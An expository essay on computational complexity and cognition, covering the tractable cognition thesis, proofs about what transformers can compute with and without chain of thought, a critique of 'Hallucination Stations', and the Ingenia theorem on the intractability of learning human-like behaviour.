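Van Rooij and colleagues argue that theorists contradict themselves when they keep the NP-hard function as the description of what people do and add a heuristic as the description of how they do it. In the cake example, a thinker starts out blaming Tom, and her heuristic is to change one belief at a time for as long as that increases coherence. The heuristic leads her to go on blaming Tom, but the coherence model predicts that she will blame the dog. An experiment that confirmed one prediction would refute the other. If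 people do use the heuristic, they compute whatever function the heuristic computes, and the coherence model is wrong about them.

The NP-hard model still has other uses if this argument is right. Van Rooij and her co-authors accept it as a working hypothesis until somebody finds the right function. It can also serve as a standard for judging people's answers, though van Rooij doubts that comparing people with a standard no physical system could meet makes sense.

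A heuristic that is easy to use could still be hard to find, which leaves open how people came to have good ones. Van Rooij's talk includes a calculation for a toy world with ten yes/no cues and fifty possible actions. A person in this world has three short heuristics and a rule for choosing between them, which can be put together in about 10^27 ways. To act correctly in half of all situations, the person needs only five of the cues and three of the actions to be right, which reduces the number of combinations to about 10^10. Neither number proves that finding good heuristics is intractable, since a search need not try every combination.

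Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths's resource-rational analysis gives a more systematic account of which shortcuts people should take. They assume that thinking takes time and effort, and look for the algorithm a brain could run that best balances these against the quality of its answers. For instance, a person might consider two or three explanations for the missing cake and stop when more thought would probably not be worth the time and effort.

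If the candidates include only algorithms that a brain can run in the time available, the chosen algorithm is tractable by definition. It computes a different function from the NP-hard model, so this approach replaces that model rather than explaining how people compute it. Finding the best algorithm may be extremely hard, but evolution, learning or the theorist has to do that, not a person who already has the algorithm and is using it to answer a question. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational*, calls the idea that the brain is rational given its limited resources a retreat from the claim that it is rational. He also denies that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality in any reasonable sense. This retreat doesn't weaken the explanation of how people answer in time, because that explanation doesn't need them to be fully rational.

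### Birds and aerodynamics

Chater and Oaksford defend their probabilistic models by arguing that a theorist can use an NP-hard function to explain why people's behaviour is successful while claiming only that people behave "as if" they calculated it. They draw an analogy with birds. Aerodynamics helps to explain why birds can fly, but birds know nothing about aerodynamics, and they stay in the air even if the calculations are intractable.

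Van Rooij and colleagues consider two things "as if" could mean here. The first is that the brain produces the right outputs by a physical process that isn't computation. Scientists have made similar claims about soap bubbles, which were supposed to find the shortest network connecting a set of points, an NP-hard problem, but these claims have not held up. The second is that the brain computes the function unconsciously, with neurons that don't represent anything like the laws of probability. The brain would still be running an algorithm, and a hardness proof applies to all algorithms.

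Evolution or long practice might also have worked out the answers in advance, so that people only need to look them up. This would avoid the problem only for inputs that had already been covered. People understand sentences that nobody has said before, and the number of such sentences is unlimited. A brain that stored an answer to each would face the same difficulty as Aaronson's table of all possible conversations. The remaining readings of "as if" are that people use heuristics or approximations. Van Rooij and her co-authors reject both for the reasons already given.

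They do accept one version of the idea, that people might compute a tractable function that agrees with the NP-hard one on all the inputs they normally meet. An explanation of this ability would have to mention those inputs, just as an explanation of how birds fly has to mention the weather as well as the wings, because birds fly well in ordinary weather and badly in a violent storm. People would seem to compute the NP-hard function until somebody gave them an input from outside the normal range. If P ≠ NP, the two functions must differ on infinitely many inputs outside that range.

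This is a reasonable compromise. Chater and Oaksford can keep their explanation of why people's answers are good, but they have to say under what conditions the answers are good, and those conditions can be tested.

### Factoring in one's head

All these replies assume that people can't solve NP-hard problems in full. Aaronson sees excellent reasons to think that they can't, such as their inability to factor enormous numbers in their heads. Some people could work out that 8,633 is 89 × 97, but a number with hundreds of digits is out of reach. The question of whether a number has a factor below a given limit is in NP, because anyone who is shown the factor can check it by division. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would therefore answer this question too.

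The same reasoning counts against the idea that people fully solve an NP-hard problem whenever they understand language. If listeners always solved Ristad's pronoun problem correctly, however long the text, someone could factor a large number by translating questions about its factors into long stories full of "he" and "him" and asking a listener who each pronoun referred to. In practice, the listener would lose track of the characters within a few sentences.

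Aaronson doubts that people can solve even every problem in P without help. Testing whether a number is prime takes only polynomial time, but a person would need pencil and paper to do it for a large number. If pencil and paper are allowed, it is unclear why a computer should be ruled out. The limits of unaided thought are also hard to determine. Aaronson mentions work by Andrew Drucker, who used a collection of stock photographs to extend the memory available for mental arithmetic. Polynomial time may be too generous a limit on what people can do in their heads, even if van Rooij is right that it is too strict in other respects.

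People can sometimes answer a question quickly because they notice something that makes it easy. Anyone can see that 1,001 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 1,000 holes. Aaronson points out that if the satisfiability programs of the time were given this puzzle as a list of logical conditions, they would try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. But a person only has to compare the number of pigeons with the number of holes, which a simple program can also do. The example shows that people can recognise an easy special case, but it doesn't show that they can solve the general problem.

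If the tractable cognition thesis is right, human question answering is a restricted function that people can compute quickly on the questions they normally meet. On other questions they may be slow, make mistakes or give up. A proof that some model of answering is NP-hard would then show that the model overstates what people do and must be revised. If a brain computes this function in a realistic time, and the invariance thesis holds for brains, then some efficient program computes it too. The Ingenia Theorem is compatible with this because it concerns how hard it is to find such a program.

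## What a language model can compute before it answers

Even if some efficient program could answer questions as people do, a language model might be too limited to run it. People can take longer over a harder question, but a language model that has to answer at once does the same amount of arithmetic for every question of the same length. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) counted the operations a small Llama model performs on a prompt of 17 tokens (words or parts of words). The total was always 109,243,372,873, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or set an algebra puzzle. According to this argument, if a question needs more computation than the model does, the model can answer correctly only by luck.

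### One pass through the network

Most current language models are transformers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how a transformer computes its next token. The transformer first turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of d numbers that depends on the token and its position. It then passes all the vectors through a fixed number of layers.

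Each layer begins with attention, which lets every position gather information from itself and the positions before it. The layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each position. To update position i, it takes the dot product of the query at i and the key at each position j ≤ i, which gives a score s_ij. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik), and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. In "Ann thanked Bill because he had cooked", the query at "he" might match the key at "Bill" best, so that most of the update comes from "Bill". The layer then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes the next token from the vector at the last position.

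Attention compares about N²/2 pairs of positions in a text of N tokens, so going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 raises the number of comparisons from about 500,000 to about two million. Each comparison takes about d multiplications, where d is the length of the vector that represents each position. Attention therefore takes on the order of N² × d operations per layer, while processing each position separately takes on the order of N × d².

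Sikka and Sikka count only N² × d because, they say, N is usually much larger than d. Their own measurement is an exception, with N = 17. N² × d is then less than three million operations per layer even if d is 10,000, so nearly all of the 109 billion operations must come from processing each position separately. The number of operations therefore grows roughly in proportion to length for short texts, and the N² term dominates only when the text is long.

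### Many operations, few steps

A language model can perform an enormous number of operations in a single pass, but few of them can build on one another's results. Each layer processes all positions at the same time, and the model uses the same number of layers for a long question as for a short one.

Complexity theorists study this kind of limit with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each compute one bit. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC0 contains the yes/no problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. The gates can compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which is 1 if most of its inputs are 1.

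Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that every yes/no problem a transformer can solve in a single pass is in TC0. A constant-depth circuit can perform each operation in a layer, such as multiplying two numbers or averaging many, and the number of layers is fixed, so the whole pass also needs only constant depth. TC0 includes adding, multiplying and dividing long numbers, so the comparison with n-gram models, which cannot add integers of arbitrary length, understates what transformers can compute.

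But some easy tasks are probably outside TC0. One is finding the final order of five cups in a row after a list of instructions such as "swap the first and the fourth". Anyone can do this by following the list, but the problem is outside TC0 unless TC0 equals a class called NC1, which theorists doubt. Solving systems of linear equations is outside TC0 unless TC0 = P, and satisfiability is outside it unless TC0 = NP. Nobody has proved that TC0 differs from P, so these limits are conjectures too, though widely believed.

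The theorem also applies only to sufficiently long inputs, which for the cups may be very long. A network can combine the instructions in pairs, all at once, so that each pair becomes one rearrangement, and then combine the results in pairs again until one remains. Ten rounds are enough for a thousand instructions and twenty for a million. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, use a tree of such combinations to build transformers for all such tasks, with a number of layers that grows as the logarithm of the input length. A model with dozens of layers might therefore be deep enough for any list of instructions it is likely to receive, if training found the right weights.

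### Precision and uniformity

Merrill and Sabharwal assume that a transformer processing n tokens stores each number in about log n bits. This is enough to identify any position in the text, but too few to encode the whole text in one number. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything a computer can relied on unlimited precision.

Real models usually use 16 or 32 bits per number, whatever the length of the text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer that rounds to a constant number of bits after every operation can solve only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates, so it cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of 1s. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) showed that a transformer can still solve only problems in TC0 when the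 number of bits grows polynomially with the length of the text, provided that it rounds each sum only once, at the end.

The other assumption is about how the circuits for different input lengths are related. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem needs a separate circuit for each length. If the circuits could be completely unrelated, someone could build answers to unsolvable problems into them, much as van Leeuwen and Wiedermann did with their stored queries. Merrill and Sabharwal rule this out by requiring a single program with very little memory to generate all the circuits. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) strengthened the result by requiring the program to be very fast as well. With this stricter condition, at least one limit needs no unproven assumption. Eric Allender showed in 1999 that such circuits cannot compute the permanent of a square table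 of numbers, which one gets by multiplying together one entry from each row and column and adding up the products for all possible choices.

### Writing out the steps

These limits change if the model writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass can start from the result of the last one. For the cups, the model can write down the new order after each instruction, so no single pass has to apply more than one instruction.

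Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five. With a chain of thought, the transformers solved the task well. Li and colleagues also trained transformers to predict the intermediate results without feeding those results back in. This worked for adding up moderately long lists of numbers modulo 7, which is in TC0, but not for the cups. So the chain of thought helped by allowing more steps, not only by giving the transformer more to learn from.

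Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can simulate any ordinary computer by generating intermediate tokens before it answers. Their proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer has no tape, but it can compute what the tape contains from these records. It adds up the earlier moves to get the machine's current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote then.

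A computation of t steps thus takes about t tokens. In the other direction, a computer can imitate a transformer that reads n tokens and writes t more in about n² + t² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, since each new token requires looking back at all the earlier ones. The results for different lengths are:

| Length of the chain of thought | Yes/no problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
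| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n tokens | At most those that need only logarithmic memory |
| About n tokens | All those that take a Turing machine about n steps, including the cups, but none that need much more than n² |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly those in P |

A very short chain of thought hardly helps because few such chains are possible. A chain of log₂ n yes/no tokens has only n possible versions, and a constant-depth circuit could check them all at once.

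The tokens also have to contain intermediate results. Li and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a model wrote only a row of dots before its answer and did no better than when it answered directly. Blank tokens can still help if the model also runs its layers repeatedly. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proved that such transformers can solve every problem that many processors can solve very quickly in parallel, though theorists believe this class is still smaller than P.

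Merrill and Sabharwal's construction is unrealistic in some ways, including its use of attention that ignores every position except the best matches. Li and colleagues use standard attention and constant precision, but they allow a different transformer for each input length, so their transformers can solve even some problems that no single program can solve. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) that a single transformer with standard attention can imitate any Turing machine if it also encodes the distances between tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that this imitation is exponentially slow. Their own construction uses standard attention and heavy rounding and needs only about one token per step, but the number of layers and the size of the vectors must grow, though slowly, with the length of the computation. They estimate that a common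 16-bit number format would be precise enough for texts of up to about 10^38 tokens.

Brösamle and Eckstein also let the model replace its chain of thought with a summary from time to time. The text it reads then only has to be as long as the memory the computation needs, even if the computation takes many more steps.

Once a chain of thought is at least about as long as the question, lengthening it enough lets transformers solve more problems. For example, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that, for questions of length n, about n^1.01 tokens are enough for some problems that transformers cannot solve with about n. But it is hard to prove that a particular problem needs a long chain. The largest bounds in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) grow only slightly faster than n. Proving that a problem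 needs n² tokens would mean proving that a Turing machine needs a similarly long time to solve it, which has been extremely difficult even for NP-complete problems.

### Hard for every fast machine

A computer can simulate, in polynomial time, a transformer that writes a polynomially long chain of thought. If the transformer could solve every case of an NP-hard problem, the computer could do so in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. Since language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, the argument also has to assume that some problems in NP lie outside BPP. More layers or better training would not change this as long as the total work stayed polynomial.

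However, this is equally true of a laptop, with or without a language model. A language model could solve NP-hard problems with an exponentially long chain of thought, just as an ordinary computer could in exponential time.

### *Hallucination Stations*

Sikka and Sikka reach a much stronger conclusion. They claim as a theorem that a language model, or an agent based on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" when given a prompt of N tokens that contains a task "of complexity O(n³) or higher", where n is smaller than N. They count even a correct answer as a hallucination if the model did not properly carry out the task.

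The proof applies the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, to the N² × d operations of a single pass. According to the theorem, computers can solve more problems if they have substantially more time. Some problems therefore take longer than a single pass, and a model that answers in one pass cannot solve them. This is correct, but running time is a poor guide to what a single pass can do. Following the instructions for the cups takes only about n steps, far fewer than N² × d, but this task is probably outside TC0.

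The time hierarchy theorem also doesn't show that any of Sikka and Sikka's examples is too hard for a language model. Its proof constructs an artificial problem that every faster machine gets wrong on at least one input. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) urges caution about the practical meaning of similar proofs that language models must hallucinate. Those proofs use problems that no computer can solve.

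Multiplying two n × n matrices is one of Sikka and Sikka's examples, but it falls well within their limit. The school method takes about n³ steps. The prompt has to contain both matrices, so its length N is at least 2n², and N² is at least 4n⁴. For two 100 × 100 matrices, the school method takes a million multiplications, while N² is at least 400 million. Mathematicians have also known faster methods since 1969.

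Another example is listing every string of k tokens from a given set. There are 1,048,576 strings of twenty 0s and 1s, and the list is just as long for a person or a laptop as for a model. The model makes a new pass for every token it writes, so the limit on one pass does not apply to the whole list. Sikka and Sikka add that a model could not correctly say how many such strings there are, but in this case that only requires doubling 2 nineteen times to get 2^20. A model that replied that the full list was too long to write out would not be hallucinating.

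Sikka and Sikka doubt that longer reasoning overcomes these limits. They argue that every reasoning token still comes from the same limited kind of pass, and that a single step of the task may need more computation than one pass can do. But Merrill and Sabharwal's construction divides any computation into steps small enough for one pass, so a task of n³ steps takes about n³ tokens. Sikka and Sikka's better argument is that models can write far fewer tokens than many complex tasks would need. When n is 1,000, for example, n³ is a billion. This argument shows that some tasks are too long for a model in practice, but not that the model must fail at every task that takes more than N² × d steps.

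They also accept that several models working together can do more than a single model can, and mention systems that combine language models with more rigorous methods. This undermines their claim about agents, because an agent that can run programs is not limited to the arithmetic in its model's forward passes.

### Twenty cities

In Sikka and Sikka's last example, one agent claims to have found the shortest tour that visits twenty cities and returns to the start, and another agent has to verify the claim. There are 19!/2 possible tours, or about 6 × 10^16, which they round to 10^17. A computer that checked a billion tours a second would need about two years. Sikka and Sikka assume that the second agent has to compare every tour because it may not use "precomputed bounds, heuristics, or other approximations".

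But an exact method from the early 1960s avoids comparing all the tours. For each group of cities, it finds the shortest route from city A through the whole group to each possible final city. For example, the shortest route through B, C and D that ends at D must reach D from either B or C. The method has already found the shortest routes through B and C that end at each of those cities, so it adds the leg to D to both and keeps the shorter route. For twenty cities this takes about 45 million additions, which a laptop can do in less than a second.

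Suppose a model with d = 3,000 has to find the shortest tour in one pass. The question must list 190 distances, which might take 1,000 tokens, so N² × d is three billion. That is more than sixty times the number of additions the method needs, so the task is not too long even by Sikka and Sikka's measure. The TC0 theorem doesn't rule it out either, because the theorem doesn't apply to any fixed number of cities. But the model could do the calculation only if training had given it weights that carry out this method, or an equally good one, within its few dozen layers. It seems much more likely that the model would name a tour that looks short but may not be the shortest.

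With a chain of thought, the model could carry out the method step by step. Even at one token per addition, it would have to write 45 million tokens, but the largest models Sikka and Sikka mention can read about a million at a time. Writing them would take about five days at a hundred tokens a second.

Some maps take far less work to solve. If the twenty cities lie around a lake, with each 10 km from the next and no two closer than that, any tour has twenty legs of at least 10 km, so no tour can be shorter than 200 km. The tour around the lake is exactly 200 km. The model could prove in two sentences that this tour is the shortest, without comparing it with other tours. The proof may be much longer for less regular maps.

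*With a solver*, the model only has to copy the 190 distances into a program and report the result, because the program does the search. The model could still misunderstand the question or copy a distance wrongly. It can also check the other agent's claim by comparing the length of that agent's tour with the solver's.

The solver does not make the problem easy in general. At a billion additions a second, the same method would take more than two days for forty cities and over 15,000 years for sixty. Better solvers rule out most tours early and have found provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of points. But if P ≠ NP, no solver, with or without a language model, can find the shortest tour in polynomial time for every map.

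## The case that learning to answer like a human is intractable

A network may be able to run a good method for answering questions even if nobody knows which weights would make it do so. Engineers look for such weights by training the network on examples. In their 2024 paper, van Rooij and colleagues argue that no learning method can find, in a realistic amount of time, a program that answers like a person, even under far better conditions than engineers have in practice.

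### Dr. Ingenia's problem

The argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She draws examples from a situation-behaviour distribution D, which gives the probability that a person meets a particular situation and responds in a particular way. For question answering, a situation is a question with its context and a behaviour is an answer, so one example might be "Is a whale a fish?" paired with "No". Ingenia wants a program that gives human-like answers to new questions from the same distribution.

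Van Rooij and colleagues give her five advantages:

- She can draw her examples at random and without bias.
- The examples contain no errors, noise or irrelevant material.
- She may use any method, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- She needs only a small chance of success, and success means matching people slightly more often than guesswork would.
- At least one program that meets this standard definitely exists.

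Real engineers mostly train their systems on text from the internet, often without knowing exactly who wrote each passage or what situation prompted it. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if Ingenia's problem is intractable despite her advantages, the real problem must be at least as hard.

If human thinking is a form of computation, as the paper grants for the sake of argument, then some program already generates the behaviour in D. A suitable program is therefore guaranteed to exist, and Ingenia only has to find that one or another that resembles it a little.

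### How little counts as success

Van Rooij and colleagues need an exact definition of this task to prove anything about it. They write each question as a string of n bits and each answer as a string of m bits. B is the set of all possible answers, and B_s is the set of answers that people might give to question s. At least one possible answer must lie outside B_s, since otherwise no answer would count as a mistake.

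They call the resulting problem AI-by-Learning. The input is a whole number K and a way of drawing examples from D. The task is to find a program, at most K bits long, for an algorithm A that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr_{s∼D_n}[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left-hand side is the probability that A gives an acceptable answer to a random question from D. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a random guess is acceptable, so ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat guessing. Ingenia's method may fail when it draws unhelpful examples, but it must find a suitable program with probability at least δ(n).

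For yes/no questions with one acceptable answer each, guessing is right half the time, so if ε is 0.05, Ingenia needs a program that is right 55% of the time. For a request such as "Name a river in France", nearly all strings of letters are unacceptable, so guessing almost never works, and the program only has to give an acceptable answer 5% of the time. It could reply "the Seine" every time, because it doesn't have to give each answer as often as people do.

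Both δ and ε may shrink as the questions get longer, but each must stay above 1/n^d for some constant d once n is large enough. With d = 2 and n = 100, a program that answered 50.01% of yes/no questions correctly would be good enough.

K represents the memory Ingenia has for her program. She can buy more, but the amount is always limited. She may restrict herself to any kind of program she finds suitable, such as neural networks, as long as that kind includes at least simple feedforward networks, logic circuits or finite-state machines. Van Rooij and colleagues think it would be reasonable to require more, because people can in principle produce endlessly many new sentences and, with pen and paper, carry out any computation. But the proof doesn't need the stronger requirement.

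Ingenia may also limit herself to programs that run in polynomial time, so the theorem applies even if answering itself is easy.

### Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof starts from Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues describe as a somewhat unnatural problem with no special connection to human thinking. The input is a number k and a source of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. One can think of x as a yes/no question and of y as its answer. The source is guaranteed to be one of two kinds:

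- **Perfect:** some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y from x.
- **Chance:** no program of at most k bits predicts y with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−γ)), where γ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to tell which kind it is. (The paper uses δ for γ, but this constant is unrelated to the δ(n) in AI-by-Learning.) For n = 100 and γ = 0.1, the term added to 1/2 is about 10^−19. Guerzhoy restates the bound as 1/2 + 1/2^n, which is stricter than the original.

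In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, Hirahara (2022) proved that telling perfect sources from chance sources is NP-hard. Ker-I Ko had asked around 1990 whether learning efficient programs is NP-hard, and had shown that the techniques behind the vast majority of proofs in complexity theory could not prove that it is. Because Hirahara's reduction is randomized, concluding that no fast algorithm exists requires assuming that some problems in NP are not in BPP.

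The sources in Hirahara's theorem are polytime-sampleable distributions, meaning that a fast program can generate the pairs. The problem is NP-hard even for an algorithm that can inspect the circuit that generates the pairs. In a chance source, short programs fail even with unlimited running time.

### Locks and keys

Hirahara's proof hides the answers with a kind of encryption. In a simplified version, each question contains a locked safe with the answer inside. The safe has hundreds of locks, each with its own long random key, and anyone with enough of the right keys can open it. The same keys work for every question even though the answers change, so a program that contains enough of them always gets the answer. Without enough keys, a program can do no better than a coin toss.

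A short program can hold only a few keys, which may or may not be enough to open the safe. Suppose the safe opens for anyone who has at least one key from each of certain pairs. Deciding whether a given number of keys is enough is then the vertex cover problem, which the host faced when she had to separate quarrelling guests by withdrawing a limited number of invitations. The source is perfect if the keys that fit into a short program are enough, and it is a chance source if they are far from enough. A fast method for distinguishing these cases would therefore solve an NP-hard problem.

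But finding a program that contains all the keys is easy. In Hirahara's construction, the answer is "yes" when the bits in certain positions of the question add up to an odd number. Suppose that questions have three bits and that the examples are 110 with "yes", 011 with "yes" and 111 with "no". Changing 110 to 111 changes the answer, so the third position counts. The answer to 011 is "yes", so the second position can't also count, and since the answer to 110 is "yes", the first position must. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, finds these positions quickly even when questions are long. Hirahara points out that the hard part is deciding whether such a rule can be compressed into a short program.

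This makes the size limit K important. A list of the positions that count takes about n bits, one for each position. In the cases that Hirahara proved hard, the program must therefore be shorter than about n bits, the length of a single question. Language models are much longer than the questions people ask them. A model with eight billion 16-bit parameters takes up 1.28 × 10^11 bits, 160 million times the length of an 800-bit question.

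Allowing longer programs would not make learning easy in general, though. Leslie Valiant noted in 1984 that learning can be proved hard without a tight size limit, under the kind of assumption that cryptography depends on. Suppose that a secure cipher with a secret key turns each question into a "yes" or "no" that looks random. Any learner that reliably did better than guessing on new questions would have broken the cipher, however long its program was. But assuming that secure ciphers exist is stronger than assuming that some problems in NP lie outside BPP. Nobody has proved the same result from NP-hardness alone, and Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed in 2008 that a common kind of reduction can't be used to prove it unless another widely believed conjecture is false.

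The kind of program the learner looks for matters too. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language and literature, reported on a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem, and included the qualification "without additional assumptions on the class of models". An engineer who knew that the right program only added up bits, and who didn't mind its length, could solve Hirahara's examples without difficulty by using Gaussian elimination.

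### Turning a learner into a detector

Suppose somebody had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues show how to use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

Take any source of pairs for Perfect-vs-Chance and set K = k. Run the learning method on examples from this source, as if the strings x were questions and the bits y were people's answers. The method returns a program. Then draw new pairs, since the program may have memorised the old ones, and measure the fraction for which it predicts y correctly. Repeat the process several times and keep the program with the best score. If that score is clearly above one half, answer "perfect", and otherwise answer "chance".

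Suppose δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. If the source is perfect, some short program predicts every answer, so each run of the learning method has at least a 10% chance of finding a program that is right at least 55% of the time. The probability that 44 runs all fail is at most 0.9^44, which is just under 1%. If the source is a chance source, no program within the size limit is right noticeably more than 50% of the time, so the learning method can't return one.

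Testing each program on 7,000 new pairs, with a dividing line at 52.5%, is enough to tell a program that is right 55% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, implies that a program that is right 50% of the time has less than one chance in 6,000 of scoring above the line, so the chance that any of 44 such programs does so is below 1%. A program that is right 55% of the time is just as unlikely to score below the line. For either kind of source, the final answer is correct with a probability of at least 99% after 44 runs of the learning method and 308,000 tests.

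If δ and ε are both as small as 1/100, then 459 runs and about 215,000 tests per program are enough. The number of runs grows roughly in proportion to 1/δ, and the number of tests per program roughly in proportion to 1/ε². If both the learning method and the programs it finds run in polynomial time, so does the whole procedure. But no polynomial-time procedure for Perfect-vs-Chance can exist if some problems in NP lie outside BPP. The Ingenia Theorem is the result that, on that assumption, no polynomial-time method solves AI-by-Learning.

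The proof is short because it relies mostly on Hirahara's theorem. Hirahara had already pointed out that a fast learner whose programs run in polynomial time could be used to tell the two kinds of source apart. Van Rooij and colleagues add that this is true even if the learner seldom succeeds and barely beats guessing when it does.

The procedure works only if the method can learn from any source, including one built from logical puzzles. According to Guerzhoy, the paper's appendix requires the method to learn "regardless of the distribution D". He mainly objects that a method might be able to learn from human answers but not from every other source.

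### Inevitability and decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues use the theorem against the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as general as a person's, is inevitable. They describe the attempt to build AGI as a search through possible programs. They argue that anyone who claims this search is bound to succeed in practice must have a fast procedure that provably finds the program, and that the theorem rules out such a procedure.

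This is a good reply to someone who thinks that a general learning method must produce a human-like program if it has enough data. But people can have other reasons to expect success, such as a particular method having worked on similar problems before. Someone can predict that a solver will find the shortest tour of the pubs in one town without claiming that it could do so for every map.

Van Rooij and colleagues also think it "astronomically unlikely" that any system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent part of it. The theorem alone can't support that time frame. It implies that learning time eventually outgrows every polynomial, but it doesn't establish how long the questions must be before learning becomes impractical. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that the problem may be solvable in practice for trivially simple situations. For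 example, a method that took n^(log₂ n) steps would not be polynomial, but for n = 100, a computer that performed a billion steps per second would finish in less than six hours.

Van Rooij and colleagues call existing AI systems "decoys". They conclude that these systems fail to solve the learning problem, because engineers either use a fast procedure or stop a slow one early. They argue that the systems, however impressive they seem, "fail to capture the distribution of human behaviour even approximately" and are wrong in exponentially many situations. They attribute any apparent likeness to humans to undemanding tests, and cite more rigorous tests in which the likeness disappears.

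This claim is much stronger than saying that AI systems make mistakes. With ε = 0.05, a program would meet the theorem's standard by giving the human answer to 55% of yes/no questions. Van Rooij and colleagues are therefore claiming that existing systems can't reliably do even slightly better than guessing across the full range of human situations. The theorem implies only that every fast learning method fails on some source of data, which is weaker because a method that fails on one source may succeed on another.

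A program can also be wrong in exponentially many situations and still answer most questions as people do. There are 2^100 possible questions of 100 bits, so a program that answered 99% of them as people do would still be wrong about more than 10^28.

### Building a mind in pieces

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that learning a model of language, reasoning or perception alone is as intractable as learning a model of the whole mind, because none of these abilities is limited to a fixed range of situations. They accept that some narrow tasks are different. Chess has a fixed board and a small set of rules, so a program can play it well without knowing anything else. The mind as a whole has no fixed range of situations, since a person who plays chess can also work out why her opponent has left the room in anger, and may later use the incident in a novel.

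They also reject the idea of building many small models and joining them. Suppose one team could quickly learn a model of memory, another a model of grammar and another a model of reasoning. If somebody could also quickly join these models into a system that answered like a person, the whole process would be a fast method for AI-by-Learning, which the theorem rules out. So either learning some of the pieces is intractable or joining them is. This argument is valid if the theorem applies to human behaviour, but it gives no further reason to think it does.

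Van Rooij and colleagues argue mainly against a view about science that they call "makeism". Makeists think that scientists can build cognition in a computer and that doing so would be enough to explain it. Some also think that nobody can explain cognition without building it. Van Rooij and colleagues trace this view to the early days of AI. In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would soon be able to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

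Another of their examples comes from Wendy Lehnert's 1977 book *The Process of Question Answering*. Lehnert asked what experiment could explain how people answer a question as simple as "What's your name?" She recommended writing a program that models the process and studying where it fails. Van Rooij and colleagues agree that experiments have limits and that scientists can learn from a model's failures. But they read Lehnert as encouraging the belief that scientists can build the abilities they want to explain, and they think their theorem refutes that belief.

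They don't reject the idea that thinking is computation. They want scientists to use mathematics and simulations to work out what a theory implies. A simulation can show that a proposed mechanism could produce some behaviour, but in their view it can't show that people's brains use that mechanism, because many algorithms can compute the same function and many physical systems can run the same algorithm.

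### A scientist with perfect data

A scientist who gave up on building a mind could still try to infer how it works from people's behaviour. In *How hard is cognitive science?*, Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) asked how hard this inference would be if the scientist faced no uncertainty. Van Rooij co-wrote the paper, which anticipates much of the later argument about Ingenia.

Its fictional scientist, Dr. Conjectura, has error-free observations, each pairing a situation with a person's behaviour. She looks for a function consistent with all of them, or for an algorithm that computes such a function. For example, she might assume that each person assigns a value to every option and chooses any option whose value is high enough. She then has to find values and thresholds that fit the observed choices. Because she wants to publish her explanation, its description must fit within some length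 K.

Without this limit, no program can solve Conjectura's problem in every language she might use for her explanations. She could test descriptions one by one, but if none fitted, she might never stop. With the limit, there are finitely many descriptions, so she could in principle test them all. But if descriptions can be up to 100 bits long, there are about 2.5 × 10^30 of them. Rich and colleagues prove that for some languages no polynomial-time method exists, even if every function the language can describe is easy to compute. Like other hardness results, this depends on assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

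Finding an explanation is still intractable if Conjectura only needs it to agree with half the observations. It is also intractable if the system she is studying has few internal states and follows simple rules. But if she happens to think of an explanation that fits, she can quickly confirm that it does by comparing its predictions with each observation.

Conjectura's explanation has to agree with a fixed set of observations, whereas Ingenia's program only has to do better than guessing, but on new questions. Neither result rules out a lucky discovery. If Ingenia found a program by accident, she could test it on new examples, as the procedure in the proof does.

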